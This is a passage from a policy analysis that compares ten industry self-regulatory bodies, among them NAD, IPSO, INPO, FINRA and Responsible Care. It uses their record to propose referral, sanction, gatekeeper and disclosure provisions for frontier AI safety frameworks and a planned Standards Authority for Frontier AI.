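| NAD and NARB (US advertising) | FTC, and lawsuits by rivals | NAD to the FTC, state attorneys general and platforms | 1 of 5 on a normal appeal panel | Public referral; 31 in 2017–18 | In 27 of 38 closed referrals, the advertiser returned to NAD or changed its advertising | Weak: a NAD lawyer did the count and left out open cases |
| ESRB (US game ratings) | Threat of legislation, shops and console makers | No known route | Not known | Loss of ratings; use unclear | Children able to buy M-rated games: 85% in 2000, 13% in 2012 | Good on the trend, weak on its cause |
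| Ukie (UK loot boxes) | Threat of legislation | No known route | None known | None of its own | Games disclosing any odds: 64% in 2021, 63% in 2024 | Good: independent checks, though of different games |
| Card networks (payment security) | Contracts, and some state laws | None needed, since banks collect the money | None known | Exclusion, apparently rare; large charges after a breach, used | 14% of assessed firms had every control in place in 2023 | Weak: small sample, no comparison group |
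| ASA (UK advertising) | Ofcom for broadcasters; Trading Standards and the CMA elsewhere | ASA to Trading Standards | About two-thirds | Media refuse the advertisement; used | 57% of influencer advertisements adequately labelled in 2024 | Fair: random sample, but the ASA did the checking |
| PCC (UK press, to 2014) | Nothing for most of its code | No known route | 10 of 17 | Compulsory publication of a ruling; used | Failed to uncover phone hacking in 2009 | Strong, but about one failure |
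| IPSO (UK press, from 2014) | Members' contracts | No known route | A majority | £1m fine; never used | Fewer accuracy complaints about one newspaper | Weak: the paper also changed editor |
| Responsible Care (US chemicals, early years) | Nothing for most of its code | No known route | None known | Expulsion; unused by 2000 | Members' plants polluted 15.9% more than similar plants | The best of the ten, but sensitive to the model |
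| INPO (US nuclear power) | NRC | INPO to the NRC | Not known | Showing findings to the NRC; twice by 2000 | Nothing separates its effect from the NRC's | Weak: every utility belongs |
| FINRA (US brokers) | SEC | None needed, since the SEC supervises it | 12 of 22 governors | Expulsion and bars; used | 7% of advisers had a misconduct record | Large dataset, but no brokers outside FINRA to compare |

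The bodies with the most outside members did not have the best results. The largest measured improvement was a drop in sales of violent games to children, which happened under a code that no federal law required shops to follow.

### Referral

Referral worked best when the public authority had power over the same conduct and firms had reason to think it would use that power. T-Mobile and Verizon stopped taking part in NAD cases when the FTC's power over phone companies was in doubt, and later came back. Managers at Peach Bottom resisted INPO's central criticism until the NRC closed their reactors. The British police had power over phone hacking throughout, but this didn't help the Press Complaints Commission while the police left most of their evidence unexamined. Speed also matters. The FTC took almost 17 months to sue COORGA.

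Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined a closely related question, namely which American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 kept a promise to police themselves. Plants were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record.

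Regulators choose which plants to inspect, so the first result doesn't prove that inspections caused the improvement. But regulators probably inspect bad plants more often, and bad plants kept their promises less often, which would make inspections look less useful than they are.

The result on threats fits Braithwaite's view that heavy-handed officials can discourage managers who already want to comply. It also suggests that a regulator helps a code more by routinely inspecting the whole industry than by threatening one firm until it signs up. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement that deters. Their result on poor compliers is the most awkward for an industry body, because those are the firms it most needs to change, and referral is useful mainly for them.

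### Outside members

There is less evidence on outside members. The Press Complaints Commission, IPSO and the ASA all had outside majorities, but only the ASA regularly stops the conduct it rules against. Its Council can judge an advertisement by looking at it, whereas the Commission depended on newspapers to tell it about hacking. The Council can also issue rulings that broadcasters have to follow. IPSO can impose a large fine, but its rules make this difficult.

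A majority of outside members can make a panel more likely to find against a firm that broke the rules, but it achieves little without a sanction. In an invented example, a panel of five decides by majority vote. Each industry member has a 40% chance of voting against the firm, each outside member has a 70% chance, and they vote independently. The panel finds against the firm 42% of the time with one outside member and 66% of the time with three.

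If complying costs the firm $2m and an adverse ruling costs it $0.2m, the outside majority raises its expected loss from about $84,000 to $131,000, and the firm still ignores the code. If the ruling costs $4m, the expected loss rises from $1.7m to $2.6m, and the firm complies. Outside members therefore matter most when the sanction is large enough for a few more adverse rulings to change the firm's decision, and less when it is tiny or so large that firms would comply even under a lenient panel.

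NAD and INPO managed without an outside majority because their insiders had their own reasons to be strict, which the Nasdaq dealers lacked. At NAD the reason was rivalry, and at INPO it was fear of a shared disaster.

Outside members may also protect a body from antitrust claims. When competitors vote to expel a rival, a court may treat the vote as a boycott. Pitofsky, in *Self Regulation and Antitrust*, warned that self-regulation gives companies a chance to damage rivals they fear they cannot beat in the market, and that clear and fair procedures help prevent this. *Self-regulating industry behavior*, an article on trade association codes, suggests adding other stakeholders to the ethics committees that influence how an association writes and enforces its code. An expulsion is easier to defend when an outsider with nothing to gain from it takes part in the decision, even if the vote would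 have gone the same way without them.

None of the ten bodies changed only its outside membership. The NASD added outside directors after the Nasdaq scandal, but it also reorganised and spent more on enforcement, so nobody can tell from its case which change mattered.

### Sanctions

Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, summarises a study he did with Nash of four trade association programmes and more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Heavier polluters were more likely to join at least one of the programmes (adverse selection), while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had expelled members for breaking the rules, and the less successful ones had not.

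The sample includes many firms but only four programmes, which differed in more than their willingness to expel members. Lenox offers the explanation as speculation. The causation could also run the other way, since an association with mostly clean members can more easily expel the few dirty ones.

Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, describes how the National Association of Chemical Distributors, whose members store and deliver chemicals for manufacturers, came to use expulsion. The association suspended several companies that missed its first self-assessment deadline in 1992. All later met the requirement and rejoined. It expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing a review of their written policies and nine more for refusing on-site audits.

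The association expelled 12 members, all for refusing to be checked. By April 2000, auditors had visited more than 120 distributors and told only three of them, about 2.5%, to correct their systems and pay for another audit. The companies with the most to hide may already have left. The association kept the names of expelled members secret, so the public could not avoid them. Nash knew of no study of whether the programme had made distribution safer.

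The chemical manufacturers' association, by its own account, expelled no members. Some firms reportedly resigned when it pressed them to improve, so members may have felt some pressure even without expulsions. But when a poor performer resigns, that doesn't change how it runs its plants.

An association depends on its members' dues, so expelling one costs it money. The manufacturers' association had 191 members in 2000. Losing a member that paid average dues would have cost it about 0.5% of its dues income, and losing one that paid ten times the average would have cost about 5%. Lenox also thinks Responsible Care would probably have collapsed if leading firms such as Dow and DuPont had left. An association can therefore discipline a small distributor much more easily than a large manufacturer whose plants may do far more harm.

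The other bodies show a similar pattern. Turning away a 14-year-old cost a shop one sale, but removing loot box games would have cost Apple much more. IPSO might have lost a publisher. Card networks rarely cut off a merchant, which would cost them fees, but they collect large sums after a breach because the money reimburses their member banks. FINRA loses an expelled broker's fees, but the broker's customers probably move to other members that also pay fees.

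In the United States, antitrust law also limits the sanctions an association can use. Lenox notes that competitors may not jointly boycott a firm outside their programme or raise its costs, so an association can punish only firms that have agreed to it, and those firms can leave if they dislike a penalty. Pitofsky thought rigid or outdated readings of antitrust law should not block well-meant programmes, but an association's lawyer may still prefer a warning letter to an expulsion.

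### Codes without a law, and laws without enforcement

The chemical distributors could expel members because the manufacturers that supplied them acted as private gatekeepers. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check how distributors handled their products, and their contracts let them inspect the distributors' sites. Many distributors faced a different inspection from each manufacturer and wanted a single audit that every manufacturer would accept. Staying in the programme saved them trouble, and they could have lost business if they left.

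As well as relying on the association, a group of 18 manufacturers paid for separate inspections that recorded, for example, how workers actually unloaded trucks. The standard audit confirmed only that the distributor had a written procedure. Responsible Care thus seems to have had more influence on its members' suppliers and distributors than on its members. Nash calls this "lead industry regulation" and suggests that codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on the firms they trade with.

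When a gatekeeper asks only for a certificate, firms may do little more than obtain one. In *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, Christmann and Taylor (2005) studied firms in China certified to international management standards and found that some followed the standards much less closely than others. How fully a firm complied depended on what its customers wanted, how closely they monitored it, the expected sanctions and the firm's own abilities.

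Gatekeepers did better with game ratings than with card security partly because compliance is easier to check. A cashier can see the letter M on a box before selling it, but a bank usually finds out after a breach whether a merchant was still testing its network six months after its audit.

Statutes failed for similar reasons. The law set severe penalties for Belgian loot box sellers, British travel influencers and Bernard Madoff, but they had little reason to expect punishment. A shop that checks every sale can be a stronger deterrent than a regulator that might never inspect.

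Gatekeepers are not a full replacement for a regulator, however, because the people whom their rules protect have no vote and usually no appeal.

### A survey of 161 voluntary schemes

*Using regulation as a last resort?* (2015), by the British conservation charity RSPB, covers far more schemes than any of these studies, though in less detail. The RSPB found 161 voluntary schemes through web searches. All came from high or upper-middle income countries, and 68% dealt with environmental issues. The RSPB scored each scheme as low, medium or high on up to three measures: whether it met its targets, whether the targets were ambitious, and how much of the industry took part.

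A scheme can do well on one measure and still achieve little. In the RSPB's example, half the firms in an industry join a scheme to cut emissions by 20%. If four-fifths of those firms meet the target and all other firms do nothing, the industry's emissions fall by only 8%.

Of the schemes with a score on each measure, 64% scored low on meeting targets, 78% on ambition and 57% on participation. Overall, 82% had at least one low score.

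The true share of weak schemes is probably above 82%, because the RSPB had all three scores for only 16% of schemes, and a scheme with only one score had fewer chances to fail. Of the roughly 26 schemes with all three scores, only one avoided a low score. That is about what we would expect if the three kinds of failure were unrelated, since a scheme would then avoid all of them 3.4% of the time.

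The RSPB also found that 34% of schemes operating alongside regulation or financial incentives, or under a credible threat of regulation, had no low score (roughly 21 of 63). Only 8% of the other schemes had none (roughly 8 of 98).

Existing measures and threats scored about equally well, averaging 0.41 and 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a threat that firms believe may work as well as a law already in force. This is consistent with Short and Toffel's finding that individual plants were less likely to keep promises made under threat, because the RSPB scored threats against a whole industry, and such threats give firms a reason to police one another.

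The RSPB calls the comparison indicative. The 98 schemes include some for which it found no information, and a few of those may have had a law behind them, which would make the real difference larger. But governments may prefer to back schemes in industries already willing to change, which would make backing look more useful than it is. Some of the scores also came from the industries' own reports.

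The charity, which campaigns for strong environmental law, concludes that voluntary approaches are "rarely if ever" an effective substitute for regulation or taxes. Its data show that most schemes were weak, but not that a law would have done better in each case, because the charity could seldom estimate what would have happened without the scheme. It cites a meta-analysis by Darnall and Sides that comes closer to estimating this. They combined nine studies of American voluntary environmental programmes and found that participants did not improve significantly compared with non-participants.

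### Standards that firms want to follow

Self-regulation has a better record in young industries whose products have to work together. In 1904 the United States had more than 600 different fittings for connecting fire hoses to hydrants, and at the Great Baltimore Fire that year some hoses did not fit. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, then worked with the government's standards agency on a national standard. Such a standard needs little enforcement, because a hose that does not meet it is useless in the next town. The engineers who wrote the internet's basic protocols also could not fine anyone, but computers had to use the protocols to connect.

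Private standards can also help a new industry grow while legislators are still learning what it does. In 2005 California planned a network of hydrogen fuelling stations, with a later target of 250. The state spent $125 million and got about 50. The main private safety code for hydrogen did not appear until 2011, and California adopted it only in 2014, so the developers of early stations had to work out safety requirements with local officials one project at a time. An earlier code would probably have helped, but it might not have saved the programme, because drivers would not buy hydrogen cars without stations, companies had little reason to build stations without cars, and battery-powered cars were winning the market.

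Public agencies still contributed to these successes. The US energy department, for example, has funded research behind the newer hydrogen codes and looks for gaps between them. The private bodies supply technical knowledge and can revise a standard quickly. The American Petroleum Institute reviews most of its standards at least every five years, while many public rules have no scheduled review.

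Self-regulation has a worse record with rules that cost a firm money and mainly protect other people. Internet companies agreed on how to connect computers, but their joint efforts against harmful content have had limited success. Electricity companies are an intermediate case, because one company's failure can black out its neighbours. They set their own reliability standards for decades without public oversight. Congress made the standards compulsory after the blackout of August 2003, which left about 50 million people without power.

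Much of the optimism about self-regulation in new industries therefore comes from rules that firms have their own reasons to follow. As with a standard hose fitting, firms have more reason of their own to adopt a common format for reporting AI incidents than to follow a rule that delays a profitable model.

### How the choice of cases affects the findings

The ten bodies are not a random sample. Researchers know about the Press Complaints Commission because of a scandal, about Visa's charges because Genesco sued, and about Responsible Care because a federal law made chemical plants publish their emissions. A body that, without attracting attention, prevented harm for 30 years or closed after two would be much less likely to appear.

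Favourable reviews tend to use the same few examples. *Self-regulating industry behavior* cites the securities industry, backed by the SEC, and advertising, backed by the FTC, and Lenox lists nuclear safety among his successes. These bodies have some of the strongest government backing in the United States, so they provide little evidence about self-regulation in an ordinary industry.

Bodies with statutory backing also have other advantages. Governments supervise nuclear plants and stockbrokers closely because failures there do so much harm, and fear of those failures also gives firms a reason to behave. INPO and Responsible Care, for example, differed in size and in how much their members competed, as well as in backing. With only ten bodies and at least that many differences between them, nobody can tell how much of a result is due to referral, outside members or sanctions.

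Stronger bodies are also harder to evaluate. King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with non-members, but almost no similar firms operate outside INPO and FINRA. The best studies therefore cover codes that firms can avoid, which are also the codes most likely to fail.

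## How to design a frontier AI safety framework that binds

The record of the ten older bodies suggests provisions for an AI company's safety framework or for the rules of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Nobody has tried most of them on AI companies, and the deadlines and sums here are illustrations.

### What triggers a referral

A referral clause needs a named event, a deadline and a recipient with legal power. For example, a company could promise to notify California's attorney general within 72 hours if it releases a model before finishing a test listed in its framework. Anyone with access to the company's records could tell whether it had finished the test before release. If the trigger were "unacceptable risk", the company would decide for itself whether the clause applied, much as OpenAI interpreted its own ambiguous wording on GPT-5.3-Codex.

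The deadline should keep running while the company objects. T-Mobile delayed its referral to the FTC by saying it would petition NAD to reopen the case. An AI company with new evidence could send that evidence directly to the attorney general.

The recipient also needs the power to enforce the particular promise. The attorney general may be unable to enforce a separate voluntary policy, so the promise has to be in the company's SB 53 document. Few companies report their own violations, so the outside evaluator should have the same duty to notify. Peach Bottom's owner had agreed in advance that INPO would send every evaluation to its insurer, so the insurer received bad ratings too.

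Defining a clear event is harder for a dangerous ability than for a missed test. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) criticises phrases such as "significant uplift", which Meta used in its framework, because two companies could test similar models and reach opposite conclusions. Ayobami would define each risk level by tasks a model can do, such as all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at an AI company, and fix the response to each level in advance.

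An AI regulator could write the test tasks and let companies run them, as the Federal Reserve has done with bank stress tests. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks wrote the scenarios they used to test whether they could survive a recession. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Reserve wrote the scenarios and banks ran them through their own models. An AI regulator would have to keep some tasks secret and replace them often, or companies could prepare their models for the test.

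### What outside members need to see

The Press Complaints Commission had an outside majority but missed phone hacking because it depended on newspapers for information. An AI panel should also have an outside majority, but its access to information may matter more than how many seats outsiders hold. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) notes that outside evaluators currently see models at the company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. It proposes a single multiyear agreement covering both funding and access, including access to models used only inside the company, so that the company could not quietly withdraw either.

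Each outside member should be able to read the full test results before a release and publish a dissent. Some results would help an attacker, so the dissent would have to leave those out. Nguyen and colleagues suggest three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the company, and classified details for officials. A member could then tell the public that a model had failed a biological weapons test without explaining how it failed.

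The outsiders may themselves depend on AI companies. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, who signed a public statement attacking Anthropic. He said numerous AI safety groups had privately agreed with the statement but felt unable to sign it "without risking relationships or future funding". Hendrycks is a critic of the company, and readers cannot check his account because he did not name the groups. But the framework could at least require panel members to disclose who has funded them, serve fixed terms that the companies cannot cut short, and wait two years before taking a job with a member company.

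### Who imposes the sanctions

In the 12 years that IPSO has had the power to impose a £1m fine, it has never done so. An AI body needs milder sanctions that it will actually use. If a company misses a test, the body could publish the breach and set a deadline for finishing the test, then send in monitors at the company's expense, then impose a fine based on revenue. A public supervisor should take the last step, which would be to suspend the model.

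Whoever imposes a sanction should not lose money by doing so. If four companies paid equal fees to SAFA, expelling one would cost it a quarter of its income. Members could instead pay several years' fees in advance, with no refund if they leave. Fines should go to the state, because a body that keeps them has a reason to be too harsh. Genesco had to sue to get money back from Visa.

Auditors need similar protection. Nguyen and colleagues compare AI companies that fund their own evaluators to the bond issuers that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis. The body could assign auditors to companies and pay them from a common fund. California has passed a law, AB 1405, that creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).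 An analysis by the California Assembly describes a bill under which a state commission would also write procedures for suspending or ending an auditor's registration. Someone would have to repeat a sample of the audits to find the lenient auditors.

### Changing a promise, leaving and never joining

SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework first and explain the change afterwards. A stronger rule would require 90 days' notice before such a change and keep the old commitments in force for any model already in training. Stricter commitments could take effect immediately. The outside members should decide whether a change weakens the framework, because a company can weaken it through what it calls a "clarification", as Anthropic did with its July amendment on automated research.

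Companies might respond by promising less to begin with. The recommendations California's governor published in November address this by having the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. A company could then rewrite only the promises that went beyond the baseline.

Northern & Shell left the British press system by not paying its subscription. An AI company's duties should continue for two years after it leaves SAFA, and indefinitely for models it released as a member. SAFA could also judge companies that never joined, as the Advertising Standards Authority does. It can buy access to their public models, test them and publish the results, but it could not test models they keep for internal use.

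A company can also drop out of a law's scope without deciding to leave. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article on early technology regulation, describes this flaw in SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill covered models that both took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100m to train. One forecast put the cost of that much computing at about $155m in 2024 and $31m in 2029, so models trained with the same amount of computing would eventually have fallen outside the bill. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but not the dollar threshold. Ayobami would let regulators cover models between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations if they have worrying abilities.

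### Data that outsiders can use

ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that from January 2027 California must publish annual reports on safety incidents and employees' warnings, but only anonymised and aggregated. The individual incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to a bill summary from the California Legislature. With so few companies, combined figures will not show which of them is getting worse. By contrast, the FTC's undercover shopping surveys put pressure on game shops partly because they named each chain.

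A company could publish a list of the tests it promised for each model, including models it uses only internally. The list would show who ran each test, when it finished, and when the company first used or released the model. Outsiders could then calculate the share of promised tests that the company finished on time. If it promised ten tests for each of 12 models and failed to finish six of the 120 on time, its compliance rate would be 95%. Outsiders could also see whether all six were for its most dangerous model.

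These data would show whether a company kept its promises, but not whether its models were safe. Nguyen and colleagues warn that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment" and that models change between measurements. They recommend certifying a company's procedures and continuous monitoring instead of a single test result. This suits the current science. But chemical companies could satisfy Responsible Care's management rules without polluting less, so a body that certifies procedures should also publish incidents.

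### Possible gatekeepers for AI

Shops and console makers enforced video game ratings without a statute. AI has possible gatekeepers too, but the most powerful have the closest ties to the companies they would police.

| Gatekeeper | What it could withhold | How independent it is |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | Computing power and a large sales channel | Least: some own shares in AI companies and compete with them |
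| Insurers | Liability cover | Mostly independent, but many are excluding AI |
| Large customers | Their own contracts | Usually independent, but the harm may fall on others |
| Government buyers | Public contracts | Independent of AI profits, but not of politics |

Cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Anthropic has also committed to spend at least $110bn on Amazon's cloud by April 2036. Amazon could therefore do Anthropic great damage by cutting off access, but it would lose a major customer, and it is also a large shareholder. After Anthropic's share offering, Amazon would hold 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, generally without votes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Anthropic went public at a valuation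 of $1.3 trillion, according to Hashim and colleagues, which would make Amazon's stake worth about $191bn. Google also sells competing models, so if it cut off access, Anthropic could accuse it of using safety as a pretext.

Insurers have fewer conflicts of interest, but many don't want the business. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies. An insurer that excludes AI has no reason to check whether a model passed its tests. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government measures to build a proper market for AI insurance. Even with these measures, cover for the worst cases may not exist. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports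 that Anthropic has told investors there may be no single insurer with the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

AI companies can also operate without full insurance cover. Anthropic's insurance did not pay for all of its $1.5bn copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*), and the company kept operating. Insurers would be able to block a model's release only if a law required developers to have cover before releasing it.

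A bank or hospital could insist on proof of completed tests before signing a contract, as chemical manufacturers insisted on audits of their distributors. These customers have good reason to ask whether a model leaks their data, but less reason to pay for a test of whether a stranger could use it to make a weapon. Large customers would probably need a shared standard, since few of them could judge the test results themselves.

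A government could ask for such tests on the public's behalf. In a March 2026 order on buying AI, the Governor of California (2026) requested recommendations on suspending contractors when courts find that they unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. The state could extend this to contractors that break safety promises, though waiting for a court ruling would make it slow. A government that wants the newest model for its military or intelligence agencies may also not want to wait for a test.

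Control over access to a whole national market would give a body much stronger leverage than a single buyer's contract, but it would also make that body a regulator. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Demis Hassabis's voluntary reviews could turn into rules on market access, while Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases from its first day.

### One skipped test under four arrangements

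Google had committed to reporting its models' abilities and limits, but in 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes them. Ayobami uses the case to show how little outsiders can verify.

The company earns $17bn a quarter, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). It has promised an outside test of whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The test takes a month, and each month without the new model costs the company $500m in sales. It releases the model without the test. As before, refusing to comply pays when

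**c > s + rF**

Here c is $500m, s includes bad publicity as well as the body's own penalties, and r and F cover action by gatekeepers as well as regulators.

| Arrangement | s | r × F | Expected loss | Does skipping the test pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary framework | $50m | 2% × $100m | $52m | Yes |
| Law that enforces the company's own text | $50m | 50% × $120m | $110m | Yes |
| Cloud marketplaces stop selling the new model until the test is done | $50m | 100% × $240m | $290m | Yes |
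| Cloud marketplaces stop selling all the company's models for a month | $50m | 10% × $2,720m | $322m | Yes |
| Supervised self-regulatory organisation | $150m | 80% × $500m | $550m | No |

Under the voluntary framework, a former employee reveals the omission a few weeks later. The company replies that this model did not need the test. It loses $50m in business, and there is a small chance that the FTC brings a deception case.

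The state law makes the attorney general more likely to investigate. The $120m in the table consists of a $1m fine, $19m in legal costs and $100m in further lost business. At its third-quarter rate of about $128,000 a minute, the company earns enough to cover the fine in less than eight minutes. To make the test worthwhile at these odds, the fine would have to be about $780m, or just over 1.1% of a year's revenue. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a year's revenue.

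The maximum fine applies to each violation and depends on severity, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, so several breaches could add up. But it would take 450 maximum fines, on top of the bad publicity, to match the cost of the test. Other effects of the law might deter the company more. A lawsuit, for example, could force it to hand over internal messages in which engineers objected to the release.

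Shareholders are another possible deterrent. For a company valued at $1.3 trillion, a 1% fall in the share price would erase $13bn, although investors might welcome an early release if nothing went wrong. Shareholders could also sue under federal securities law if the company had made a materially false statement to investors, such as saying in a document like Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it always completed its tests.

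Cloud marketplaces handle 48% of the company's sales in this example. If they drop only the new model until the company finishes the test, the company loses $240m (48% of $500m) and still sells the model directly to everyone else. If they drop all its models for a month, it loses $2.72bn, and skipping the test becomes unprofitable once the chance of this reaches about one in six. The company may think the chance is lower, because the marketplaces would lose their own share of those sales. Competing cloud providers that agreed to act together could also face an antitrust claim.

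The supervised body fines the company $100m, and its supervisor can order the model off the market until the company completes the test. The test takes a month whenever the company does it, so the order costs the company the same $500m it had tried to save. The loss from this kind of suspension grows with the cost of keeping the promise, so the regulator doesn't have to guess the right fine. The penalty still depends on someone noticing the missing test. If the chance of a suspension fell from 80% to 60%, the expected loss would be $450m and skipping the test would be profitable again.

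A private body could reach a similar result by contract. Each member could deposit $500m with an independent trustee and forfeit it if it skipped a promised test. That would raise s to $550m without a regulator. The companies planning SAFA have not announced such a contract, and a company that expected to break a promise would have a strong reason not to sign one.

### Where older industries are a poor guide

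Only about a dozen companies develop frontier models, too few for a study like King and Lenox's, which compared thousands of chemical plants. In a group this small, each departure does more damage, but each company also has more to lose from provoking new legislation for the whole industry.

AI breaches are also harder for rivals to see, because OpenAI cannot tell whether Google skipped an internal test the way Verizon can watch T-Mobile's advertisements. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic check on compliance and relies on the media, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Whistleblowers who sue over retaliation can win only injunctions and attorneys' fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements*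 (2025). An employee who lost $2m in shares for reporting a skipped test might get the job back under this law, but not damages.

Evaluators who work inside a company would depend less on such sacrifices. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that Anthropic will accept these evaluators on its own but wants other measures to slow development to apply to the whole industry. The Assure Act, a California bill, would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

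The enforcement pyramid assumes that a regulator can start gently and get tougher if a firm offends again. That is reasonable for a misleading phone advertisement, but if a model helps someone release a dangerous virus, the regulator may not have time for a second warning. Suspension should therefore be the first response when a model fails any of a few specified tests. California's governor has proposed letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, though this would not stop thieves from using a copy they had already made.

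The same is true of open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download. Once copies spread, neither the developer nor a cloud provider can withdraw them, so the important checks must all come before publication. Foreign developers may never deal with an American body. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that allies would accept standards from a body funded by American industry, and would reserve seats for allied representatives. Sam Altman's proposal for an American-led forum that certifies countries and companies goes further, because countries would need certification to access advanced models and markets. A foreign developer with its own model and a large home market could still refuse.

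### A first step or a way to delay the law

The best argument for starting with a voluntary body is that legislators can copy what works. Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents in 2023, and state laws now require them. CSIS notes that bills in Michigan and Massachusetts also include them, and it sees signs of an emerging consensus. If SAFA produced a workable incident report or a good test for biological weapons risk, a later law could adopt it.

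*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument for SB 53. AI changes so fast that an early law may lock in bad rules, while a late one may leave people unprotected. The paper proposes that companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence that officials can verify, so that later laws are better informed. SAFA could gather some of this evidence, but it lacks a public authority to verify it. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the companies' earlier offer to set standards, provided that governments and civil society take part and someone can enforce the standards.

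The argument against self-regulation is that companies can repeatedly get credit for good intentions while governments wait. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and others signed another set of ten principles in early December 2026, after a meeting with King Charles III. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (Steele, 2026) draws on financial regulation to argue that industry bodies should have only a narrow role. Delay is also more dangerous if AI soon begins to improve itself, because a body that needs two years to learn its job might be ready too late.

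So far SAFA has not stopped California from pursuing regulation. Two months after the press reported the companies' plan, the governor's office recommended compulsory standards and outside testing, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said he would work with the legislature on them from January 2027. SAFA's effect on Congress is harder to judge, because federal legislation faced strong opposition before anyone proposed SAFA.

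SAFA's founders could limit the risk of delay by writing into its contract that it will close after two years unless a public agency has begun to supervise it. Google's proposal would instead make voluntary testing compulsory once the process had proved itself, but that condition could be disputed indefinitely. SAFA's two-year deadline would give members that value the body a reason to lobby for a supervisor, although a company that disliked the tests could wait for it to close.
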